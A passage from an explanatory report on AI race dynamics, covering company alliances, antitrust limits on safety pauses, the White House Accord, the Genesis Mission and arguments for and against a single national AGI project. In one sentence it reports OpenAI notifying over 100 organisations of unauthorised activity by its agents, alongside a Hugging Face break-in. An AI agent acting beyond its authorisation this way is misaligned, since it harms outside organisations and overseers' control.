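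Siegler was already discussing the idea of "pacing the frontier" in August, before Amodei's essay, and *Pacing the Frontier* is also the title of a letter by AI company employees. Many employees seem to be more worried than their companies' release schedules suggest. According to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their most capable internal models can be safely released. Some of the debate is about keeping such models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't slow the race and would make each company's progress harder for rivals to see.

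These statements fit the theory that companies are stuck in a race they would prefer to run more slowly, but companies can also make them without giving up much. A company near the front can gain from a general slowdown that preserves the order of the competitors, and praising a rival's essay requires no sacrifice. By December the promise about evaluators had produced a concrete step, OpenAI's announcement that it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators", in the words of thezvi in *AI #197*.

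Amodei himself doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. In the second part of his essay, published with the November announcement, he called for a federal law requiring risk assessments before each new training run, outside testing, and evaluators with the same access as employees. Under his proposal, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Such a law would bind competing companies to the same rules, unlike the voluntary White House Accord.

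Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Pachocki has suggested using perplexity to track how fast AI companies are progressing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and asked other companies to do the same.

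A shared measure such as perplexity would help companies that are willing to slow down, but only if others do too. But perplexity figures are comparable only if every company tests its models on the same text and counts words in the same way. And because perplexity describes pretraining, a company could hold it steady and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

Despite the speeches about slowing down, the best outside evidence suggests that development has sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding shows how much acceleration a slowdown would have to overcome, but not whether Amodei acted on his September essay, which he published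 while METR was still at work.

METR's finding is one of the few figures in this record that a company didn't produce by itself, although Anthropic invited METR and removed a lot from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals partly by arguing that the details could show others how to go faster, so rivalry limited what the public could learn about the speed of the race.

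### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025, before the pauses.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts rated the severity of each risk in their own field from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophic outcome was, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

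Assuming companies and governments continue as they are, the experts scored competitive dynamics at 3.49, level with the two other highest risks (dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks). Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics was 16.6% (confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). They put the chance at 7% if companies and governments instead make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks.

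That is a fall of more than half. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks also fell by nine or ten points, but from about 21% to 12%, a smaller proportion. The experts may think competition is easier to manage than those risks. But Saeri and colleagues described these efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who pictured a binding international agreement would expect less racing than one who pictured better company policies.

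When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the top five. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% selected. Competitive dynamics may have ranked lower because racing causes harm through other risks on the list. For example, a company that hurries might release a model that helps someone build a weapon, and an expert could count that under either risk.

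The study records what informed people believe, and Saeri and colleagues warn that its probabilities are not calibrated forecasts. It is good evidence that many experts take the effect of racing on safety seriously, but it can't show that any particular company cut its safety work because of a rival.

### When customers pay for safety

Economists have reason to expect competition to increase safety spending in some markets. Suppose that a precaution costs a company $20 a year per customer and saves each customer $50 in damage from faulty AI. Customers who know this will pay $30 more for the safer product. A rival without the precaution then has to add it, cut its price or lose business.

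Now suppose that the same damage falls on strangers. Customers gain nothing from the precaution, so it only makes the product $20 dearer to supply, and competition pushes safety spending down. (The figures are invented.)

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from those that harm others. He finds that market forces add to the pressure from courts when the risks are small or fall on buyers, but do much less about catastrophes that harm outsiders.

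Courts could in principle make up the difference by charging companies for the harm they do to strangers, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose at most $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent five times that much expected harm.

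Trout adds that rivals can copy safety research, so each company has an incentive to let others pay for it. A bad accident would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, including that of careful companies. He proposes a specialised insurer that would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks and supervise their precautions. He discloses that he works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between the two kinds of accident doesn't depend on his proposal.

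The distinction helps explain why AI companies work hard to make their models follow instructions and protect customers' data, even in a close race. It is less reassuring about the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face was harmed as the target of the break-in, not as the buyer of a faulty product, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents are closer to the accidents that Trout expects the market to do least about.

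OpenAI and Anthropic spent heavily on security after those incidents, but some of that spending protects the companies themselves. Anthropic, for instance, now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal, which a company would want in any race. A company would give stronger evidence of its commitment to safety if it accepted a long delay, with a rival close behind, for a precaution that protected only outsiders.

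## The record so far: what companies and governments have pooled

By December 2026 there was no public sign of a centralised project in either the United States or China. American companies had pooled huge amounts of money and computing power, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI still trained frontier models separately. The American government had pooled data and computers for scientific research, and the Chinese government was steering chips and capital towards competing firms.

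### Shared chips, separate projects

The best-known alliance is Stargate, which OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. The partners planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. President Trump hosted the announcement at the White House, but the money was to come from investors, not the US government.

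Stargate puts several companies' capital behind OpenAI, which may speed up its work without removing any of its rivals. Those rivals have also formed alliances. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

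Some investors back several competitors. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI when it made its deal with Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic, rents chips to it, and owned about 14% of it in early 2025. Shared ownership could make a race slightly safer, because a company loses less when the winner is a rival it partly owns. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a 14% share of a rival's prize would lower enmity from 1 to 0.86. If Anthropic were 0.5 ahead of Google and had no other competitor, Anthropic could choose a safety level of 0.58 instead of 0.50. The gain would disappear if Google were ahead, because Anthropic owns no part of Google.

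When an alliance loosens, a partner may start a separate project. Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself. The two companies then dropped that restriction, and Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team within weeks.

Consolidation has gone further among smaller developers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, and Amazon hired the founders and much of the team of Adept. Both start-ups had been training large models, and both then mostly stopped competing with the leaders. But no two leading American developers have merged since Google combined its own laboratories in 2023. Musk founded xAI that year, and his rocket company SpaceX took it over in February 2026, which gave xAI a richer parent but did not reduce the number of competitors.

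Rising costs could still force mergers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a RAND study that found signs of a natural monopoly in the market for large AI models, meaning that one firm might serve it more cheaply than several. So far, investors have funded several firms. Suppliers are much more concentrated than developers. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML makes nearly all of the machines needed to print them.

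### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its 2018 Charter, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would work out the details of any assistance case by case, but it might typically step in once the other project seemed more likely than not to succeed within two years.

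In the race models, such a promise could help by removing a competitor near the end of the race, when the pressure to cut corners may be greatest. It would also give the leader less reason to hurry beforehand, if the leader believed that OpenAI would help it instead of trying to overtake it. The race would still continue as long as another close rival kept going.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken it, because OpenAI has not defined a safety-conscious project or explained who would judge the odds of success. Felstead argues that it makes little sense to worry about OpenAI changing its criteria when it has none. OpenAI also has far more to lose by stopping than it did in 2018. Its investors expect it to win, or at least earn a great deal, and would probably fight a decision to hand its work to Anthropic or Google.

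The clause may also be hard to carry out legally. A company can stop competing on its own, but it can't assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead thinks a court could see the resulting deal as an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm they do. But courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever the reason for them. An agreement to stop developing a product could fall into this group, even if the companies made it to prevent a disaster.

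Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. The legal risk depends on what commits the developers to pause.

| What commits the companies | How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
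|---|---|---|
| Nothing except public pressure | Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| A contract between them | They hire an outside tester and promise each other to pause | Considerable, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Each promises to pause if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
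| A law or regulation | The government requires the pause | None |

The law therefore makes it risky for companies to turn a conditional promise into a binding one, unless the government does it for them. It leaves more room for restraint that needs no contract, such as the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat this kind of parallel behaviour as an agreement. For the same reason, the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 were probably lawful, if each company decided alone. Companies would find it easier to trust each other if they talked, but a record of their talks could help someone prove that they had agreed.

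Other joint safety work carries less legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. The companies also had a commercial reason to leave them out, since testing an unreleased model would reveal a lot about a competitor's progress, and changing the law would not remove that reason.

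The leading American developers except xAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share some safety information. The Forum has published few details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how much useful information the companies exchange.

A friendly administration can't remove the legal risk by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general and private businesses can sue too. Felstead therefore proposes changing the law. An existing statute on joint research guarantees the rule of reason to companies that qualify and limits damages to actual losses, instead of the triple damages an antitrust plaintiff can normally claim, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. It could also extend a 2015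 law's exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats, although this would cover only information sharing, not a pause.

Guidance would be quicker. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements as legally safe. Felstead would like them restored, with an added section on AI safety. Andrew Ferguson voted against the withdrawal as a commissioner and now chairs the FTC, so restoring them may be politically possible. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for its view of an agreement before signing it.

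The companies have since asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can "operate safely", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column that calls the request dubious. There is some reason for suspicion, since companies with a broad exemption could cite safety while agreeing to slow down, charge more for their existing models and make it harder for newcomers to compete. The time limits and specific triggers that Felstead proposes would make such agreements harder.

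None of these reforms would make it easier for two leading developers to merge, because a separate law, the Clayton Act, bans mergers that harm competition, and an exemption for joint safety work would not change that. American law currently discourages both mergers, the deepest form of pooling, and the agreements that might make pooling less necessary.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project, but its purpose is to use AI for science. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department is building a shared platform that gives researchers access to government computers, data and AI tools. In July 2026 the White House expanded the mission to more than 15 federal agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

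In one project, the Department of Veterans Affairs will combine its health records and genetic data with the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. In another, several agencies will pool scattered molecular and clinical data to look for new uses for existing drugs. No company could easily gather these data by itself.

The amounts are small compared with what companies spend on frontier AI. The $5 billion is about 1% of what Stargate's partners said they would spend. The first awards went to 278 projects chosen from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). In October the Energy Department gave 12 larger projects a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each, while a single leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop.

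On 8 October, eleven companies also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources to the Genesis Mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The three frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, account for about a fifth of the total. They are giving researchers access to their products, not combining their research or training runs. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge* notes that it is unclear how the companies will reserve computing power for scientists when paying customers want it.

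The Defense Department was on track to commit over $200 million to the Genesis Mission in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion in the next, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One of the programme's research challenges is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components.

The government could perhaps build on this if it ever wanted a frontier project. It would already have a platform, a budget and working relationships with the main companies. Those companies have cooperated since February through a consortium set up for "pooled expertise and co-creation efforts" (quoted in FedScoop, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). But none of the announced commitments gives the government control of a frontier model or prevents a company from training one.

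### A threat to compel one company

The clearest sign that the government might use force came from a dispute in early 2026 over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

In a public statement that February, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove these limits. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to prioritise work for national defence. Amodei said the Pentagon had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would restrict its business with military contractors. He pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the Pentagon was treating Claude as essential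 to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

The Pentagon then applied the label, and Anthropic went to court. Despite the dispute, the company still took part in later joint efforts with the government: by October, Amodei had signed the White House Accord and Anthropic had made its pledge to the Genesis Mission.

The government threatened to compel a sale on its own terms, which would have left Anthropic a separate company, so the threat is weak evidence that Washington wants to merge the frontier projects. But it does show that officials were prepared to consider compulsion when a company refused them, and companies have reason to consider that when deciding whether to pool their work with the government. Nobody has tested whether the Act could force companies to combine their research.

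### Oversight without a merger

In its other measures, the administration assumes that the companies will stay separate. By early June 2026 Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The order also required the National Security Agency to develop secret tests of how well such models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony after his former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly warned him that the review might become mandatory.

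Some of the rules are secret. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. If the largest companies understand the rules better than their smaller competitors, regulation could unintentionally encourage consolidation.

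The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. It describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models don't break into other systems.
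- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They said it might make sense to turn the steps into law eventually.

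The Accord does little to pool resources. It starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests. A lenient auditor might also attract more business. The regular meetings are the most promising part, because companies could use them to share what they learn from accidents. But the Accord is voluntary, so on Felstead's reasoning it would not protect companies that used those meetings to agree on a pause.

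Some accounts overstate the agreement. Townhall reports that the companies agreed to place outside evaluators inside their laboratories, but the published text calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator and does not specify where that person works or what they may see. Anthropic and OpenAI separately promised embedded evaluators.

The Townhall column proposes a second accord, under which every frontier developer would use at least 75% of its computing power to serve customers and researchers instead of improving its own models. Unlike the first accord, this one would bind all signatories to the same limit. But in Gan's model, halving the research share to 25% causes a delay of only about four months. The accord would also be hard to enforce, since a company could count its own AI agents as users.

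In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating body. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that it will not do AI research. It had 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role of the federal government, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Its members include Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Ferguson could help to relax the antitrust guidelines, and Michael oversees the Pentagon's work on AI. Any proposal for a national project would probably have to pass through this group, but its announced task is to coordinate agencies, not companies.

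### How China directs its companies

The Chinese government has more ways to direct companies than the American one, and it uses them. A state fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in its third round in 2024. A separate fund for AI companies with about 60 billion yuan followed in early 2025. The state has also planned national clusters of data centres since 2022, mostly to move computing to regions with cheap power.

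The Chinese government's strongest influence is over which chips companies use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and that some half-built ones had to remove foreign chips. The aim was to make the country independent of American suppliers. Such policies can slow developers down in the short run. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

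This is state direction of an industry, and it could be a step towards a national project, but the companies still behave like competitors. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026 and competed for investors. A government preparing to merge its laboratories would have little reason to let them list separately.

The Chinese government could also be running a secret project. It would need a very large number of chips, which are scarce in China, and many of the country's best researchers. We might therefore expect leading companies to run short of chips for no obvious reason, or well-known researchers to stop publishing. There is no good public evidence of either so far. But a state could hide a small, early project much more easily than one that had already pooled most of the country's resources, so the lack of evidence is a better guide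 to the present size of any such project than to the government's intentions.

### What the companies keep to themselves

The frontier projects have become more secretive but have not merged. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI gives vetted security specialists fuller access to its models' cyber abilities than other customers get.

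A restricted release gives rivals a reason to hurry but makes it harder for them to catch up. Anthropic announced roughly how capable Mythos Preview was, so its competitors knew they were behind, but they could not freely study the model's answers or train their own models on them. When a company uses a model only internally and doesn't announce it, rivals get no warning and no answers to study or train on. This secrecy also lengthens the lag that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

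The gap between internal and public systems seems to be large in at least some fields. Townhall reports that unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The evidence comes mainly from the companies, and mathematicians need time to check it. It is also hard to tell from these results how many months ahead the unreleased systems are, since a model may be far ahead in mathematics but only slightly ahead in the engineering work that speeds up AI research.

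Some laws require companies to disclose more. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models the public has never seen, but these summaries need not be published. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

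These duties concern danger more than capability, so a company can meet them without telling its rivals how to build a better model. They also apply to every large developer in the market, whereas a voluntary disclosure puts only the company that makes it at a disadvantage.

The federal government has different priorities. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force on super intelligence that will coordinate the department's cases and protect American technology from misuse by foreign states and criminals. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will take over the work of an earlier group, announced in January, whose job was to challenge state AI laws in court. If the new task force challenged laws like California's and won, companies would have fewer duties to report on their internal models,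 while the government would still help them keep those models secret from foreign rivals.

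## The case for and against one national project

The best-known argument for a centralised American project comes from Aschenbrenner. He meant his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, to alarm Washington about AI as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alarmed it about the Soviet Union, according to Fortune (2025). In a chapter called *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge into a government-led effort between late 2026 and 2028. (The quotation marks are his.)

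Aschenbrenner thinks the government could avoid nationalising the laboratories by forming a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. It could use defence contracts, much as it does with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He calls his main claim a prediction, but also argues that such a project is the only sane option. In his view, no company can keep out Chinese spies, no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon ever built, and competing companies might rush through the most dangerous period.

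His safety argument depends on the size of the lead. He thinks that with a two-month lead over China, the United States would have no time to be careful. With two years, it could pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to safety research. Once China could see it was going to lose, the United States would offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

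In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) put a similar idea first among its 32 recommendations. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, defines AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commissioners want the US to acquire AGI first, so they recommend that Congress fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts and that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

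The Commission's programme would pay several companies and would not necessarily be centralised, since nothing in the recommendation stops the companies from competing with each other. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. A government could therefore adopt the recommendation in full and get a faster race among American companies, without the coordination that Aschenbrenner wants.

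Aschenbrenner's plan would improve safety only if there is a race worth winning, the merger lengthens the American lead, the people in charge use that lead to work on safety, and China lets them finish.

### Is there a race to lose?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. A country with better AI has an advantage only until others copy it. To make the advantage permanent, it would have to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want this should say so openly.

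They also argue that going faster can help the rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

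Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the work depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy. They think AI knowledge spreads more easily. But using that knowledge takes chips, so a country short of them could know exactly how a rival built its best model and still be unable to build one.

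Aschenbrenner replies that a temporary lead could be enough. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. For comparison, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. At ten times the normal pace, a country would need a lead of two or three years to open a gap that large. A four-month lead would equal just over three years of ordinary progress, which is useful but doesn't usually decide wars. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive, but only if progress is more than ten times the normal pace or the first superintelligent systems can disable an enemy's forces by hacking.

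Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would accelerate so much, because returns usually diminish and they expect hardware and electricity to become the limits. By their account, China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. They conclude that rivals would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves. Their argument counters the claim that a lead would last forever, but not the worry about what the leader might do before the others caught up. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly argues that neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because that would require a breakthrough its owner could defend.

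In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, disputes a different part of the premise, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, compare the technology companies' lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The American government also hasn't behaved consistently as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

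Kuiken responds that the United States must not wait for proof. He told Axios that Americans should always expect to be surprised by how advanced China is and not rely on intelligence agencies to warn them in time. Anthropic also argues that democracies must stay ahead, because otherwise authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. Both arguments apply even if China is not racing today.

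However, if the United States starts a crash programme because China might have one, it gives Chinese officials a good reason to start their own. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look like threats to the other. The Commission's evidence was also less specific than its recommendation. Its report describes the two countries as "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but that was a judgement about emerging technologies in general and doesn't show that China had an AGI project to beat.

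Even if China is not racing, the American companies are racing each other. A merger could still slow that race, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings weaken the national-security case for a single project more than the case for coordination at home. But they also make less drastic options more attractive, because without a foreign rival close behind, the government could regulate the companies instead of merging them.

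### Whether a merger would lengthen the lead

The most careful account of what centralising would change is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call a rough research note. Pooling all Western chips would speed up development, as the models of pooled resources suggest, but several other factors would slow it down.

A single large project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced, and it would lose the ideas that come from competition. China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

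As an invented example, suppose that separate American companies need 24 months to reach AGI and China needs 30, so the American lead is six months. Merging the companies saves six months by pooling their chips, but bureaucracy and lost competition add two, so the merged project needs 20 months. The lead grows to ten months if China carries on as before, but shrinks to four if China responds with a merger that saves it six months. The American merger lengthens the lead only if it speeds up the United States by more than it speeds up China. In this example AGI also arrives sooner, which leaves less time for safety research done elsewhere.

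The merger would also end the race among Western companies, although Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still compete. Competition between companies also helps safety in some ways, because they look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to sell more reliable products. And the merger should be compared with several companies under sensible regulation, rather than under none. Hadshar and Davidson think they could be wrong about, among other things, whether the government would regulate the companies sensibly.

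### Stealing the weights

A rival can also close the gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of theft alone justifies a government project. He wants strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres, much of which only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" already penetrated all the American frontier laboratories.

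Spies can steal useful research ideas as well as model weights. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on the most valuable ideas in an hour-long call, and that Chinese engineers already have the practical skill to use them. Ideas are much harder to guard than weights, which are a large file on a limited number of computers. Guarding ideas requires controlling what hundreds of people say, which also gets in the way of their work.

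A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, and more money and government help to do it, but it would also be a more valuable target. Suppose three companies each face one serious attack a year, with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them has its weights stolen that year is 27%. Now suppose merging halves each attack's chance of success to 5%. If the merged project still faces three attacks a year, its risk is 14%, but if it attracts nine, its risk is 37%. In this invented case, merging makes theft less likely only if the project faces no more than six attacks a year.

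Hadshar and Davidson think better security would be more effective against weaker thieves, such as criminal groups and small states, than against China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive. Centralising might therefore limit the spread of dangerous AI without protecting much of the American lead. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, by doing the work itself or by making high standards a condition of doing business. They say they are not security experts, and that their conclusion might change if only one project could be made secure enough.

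### Having time and choosing to use it

A lead gives a project slack, but the people who decide whether to use it may have been chosen for their determination to win.

They might refuse to delay even when it would make the world safer. Suppose that a three-month pause would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 8%, but raise the chance that the rival wins from 20% to 24%. An official who considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) would reject the pause, because it adds four points of one bad outcome to remove two of the other. With an enmity of 0.3, the extra four points count as only 1.2, and the pause is worthwhile. The two officials have the same lead and the same information. (The figures are again invented, and the break-even point is an enmity of 0.5.)

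A project created to beat China is likely to employ the first kind of official. Hadshar and Davidson warn that centralising for this reason could make a pause politically harder at the crucial time, even if the lead were longer. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Arbel and Tokson report that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI quickly, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was not talking about superintelligence, but a project run through defence contracts could answer to his department.

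Aschenbrenner recognises the problem. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because their safety tests look ambiguous, just as they hear that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he argues that competing start-ups would handle it worse. That may be true, but it is a reason to improve how the decision is made as well as to give it to the government.

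Someone inside the project would have to be able to insist on the delay. Today, a worried employee can resign and speak publicly, a competitor can test the product and point out its faults, and a journalist or legislator can ask questions. In a secret project, staff could not speak out, and no other Western company would have the expertise to check their work. That would leave oversight to the president, the project's director and a few members of Congress, who would get most of their information from the people they were overseeing.

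Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, and notes that during World War II Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Confirmation would help choose careful leaders, but it happens before they face the hard decisions. A stronger safeguard would be a safety office with its own staff and computing power, the legal authority to stop a training run, and the right to report to Congress without the director's permission. Congress could also write the conditions for a delay into the law that funds the project. A president determined to ignore these safeguards could still do so, but would have to do it openly.

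### How a rival might stop the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act before a project succeeds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. A state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence can spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Each state knows this, so it has reason not to try. They call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

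They argue that a national crash project would be a poor choice because its enormous site would be easy to find and attack. They want states to make deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities.

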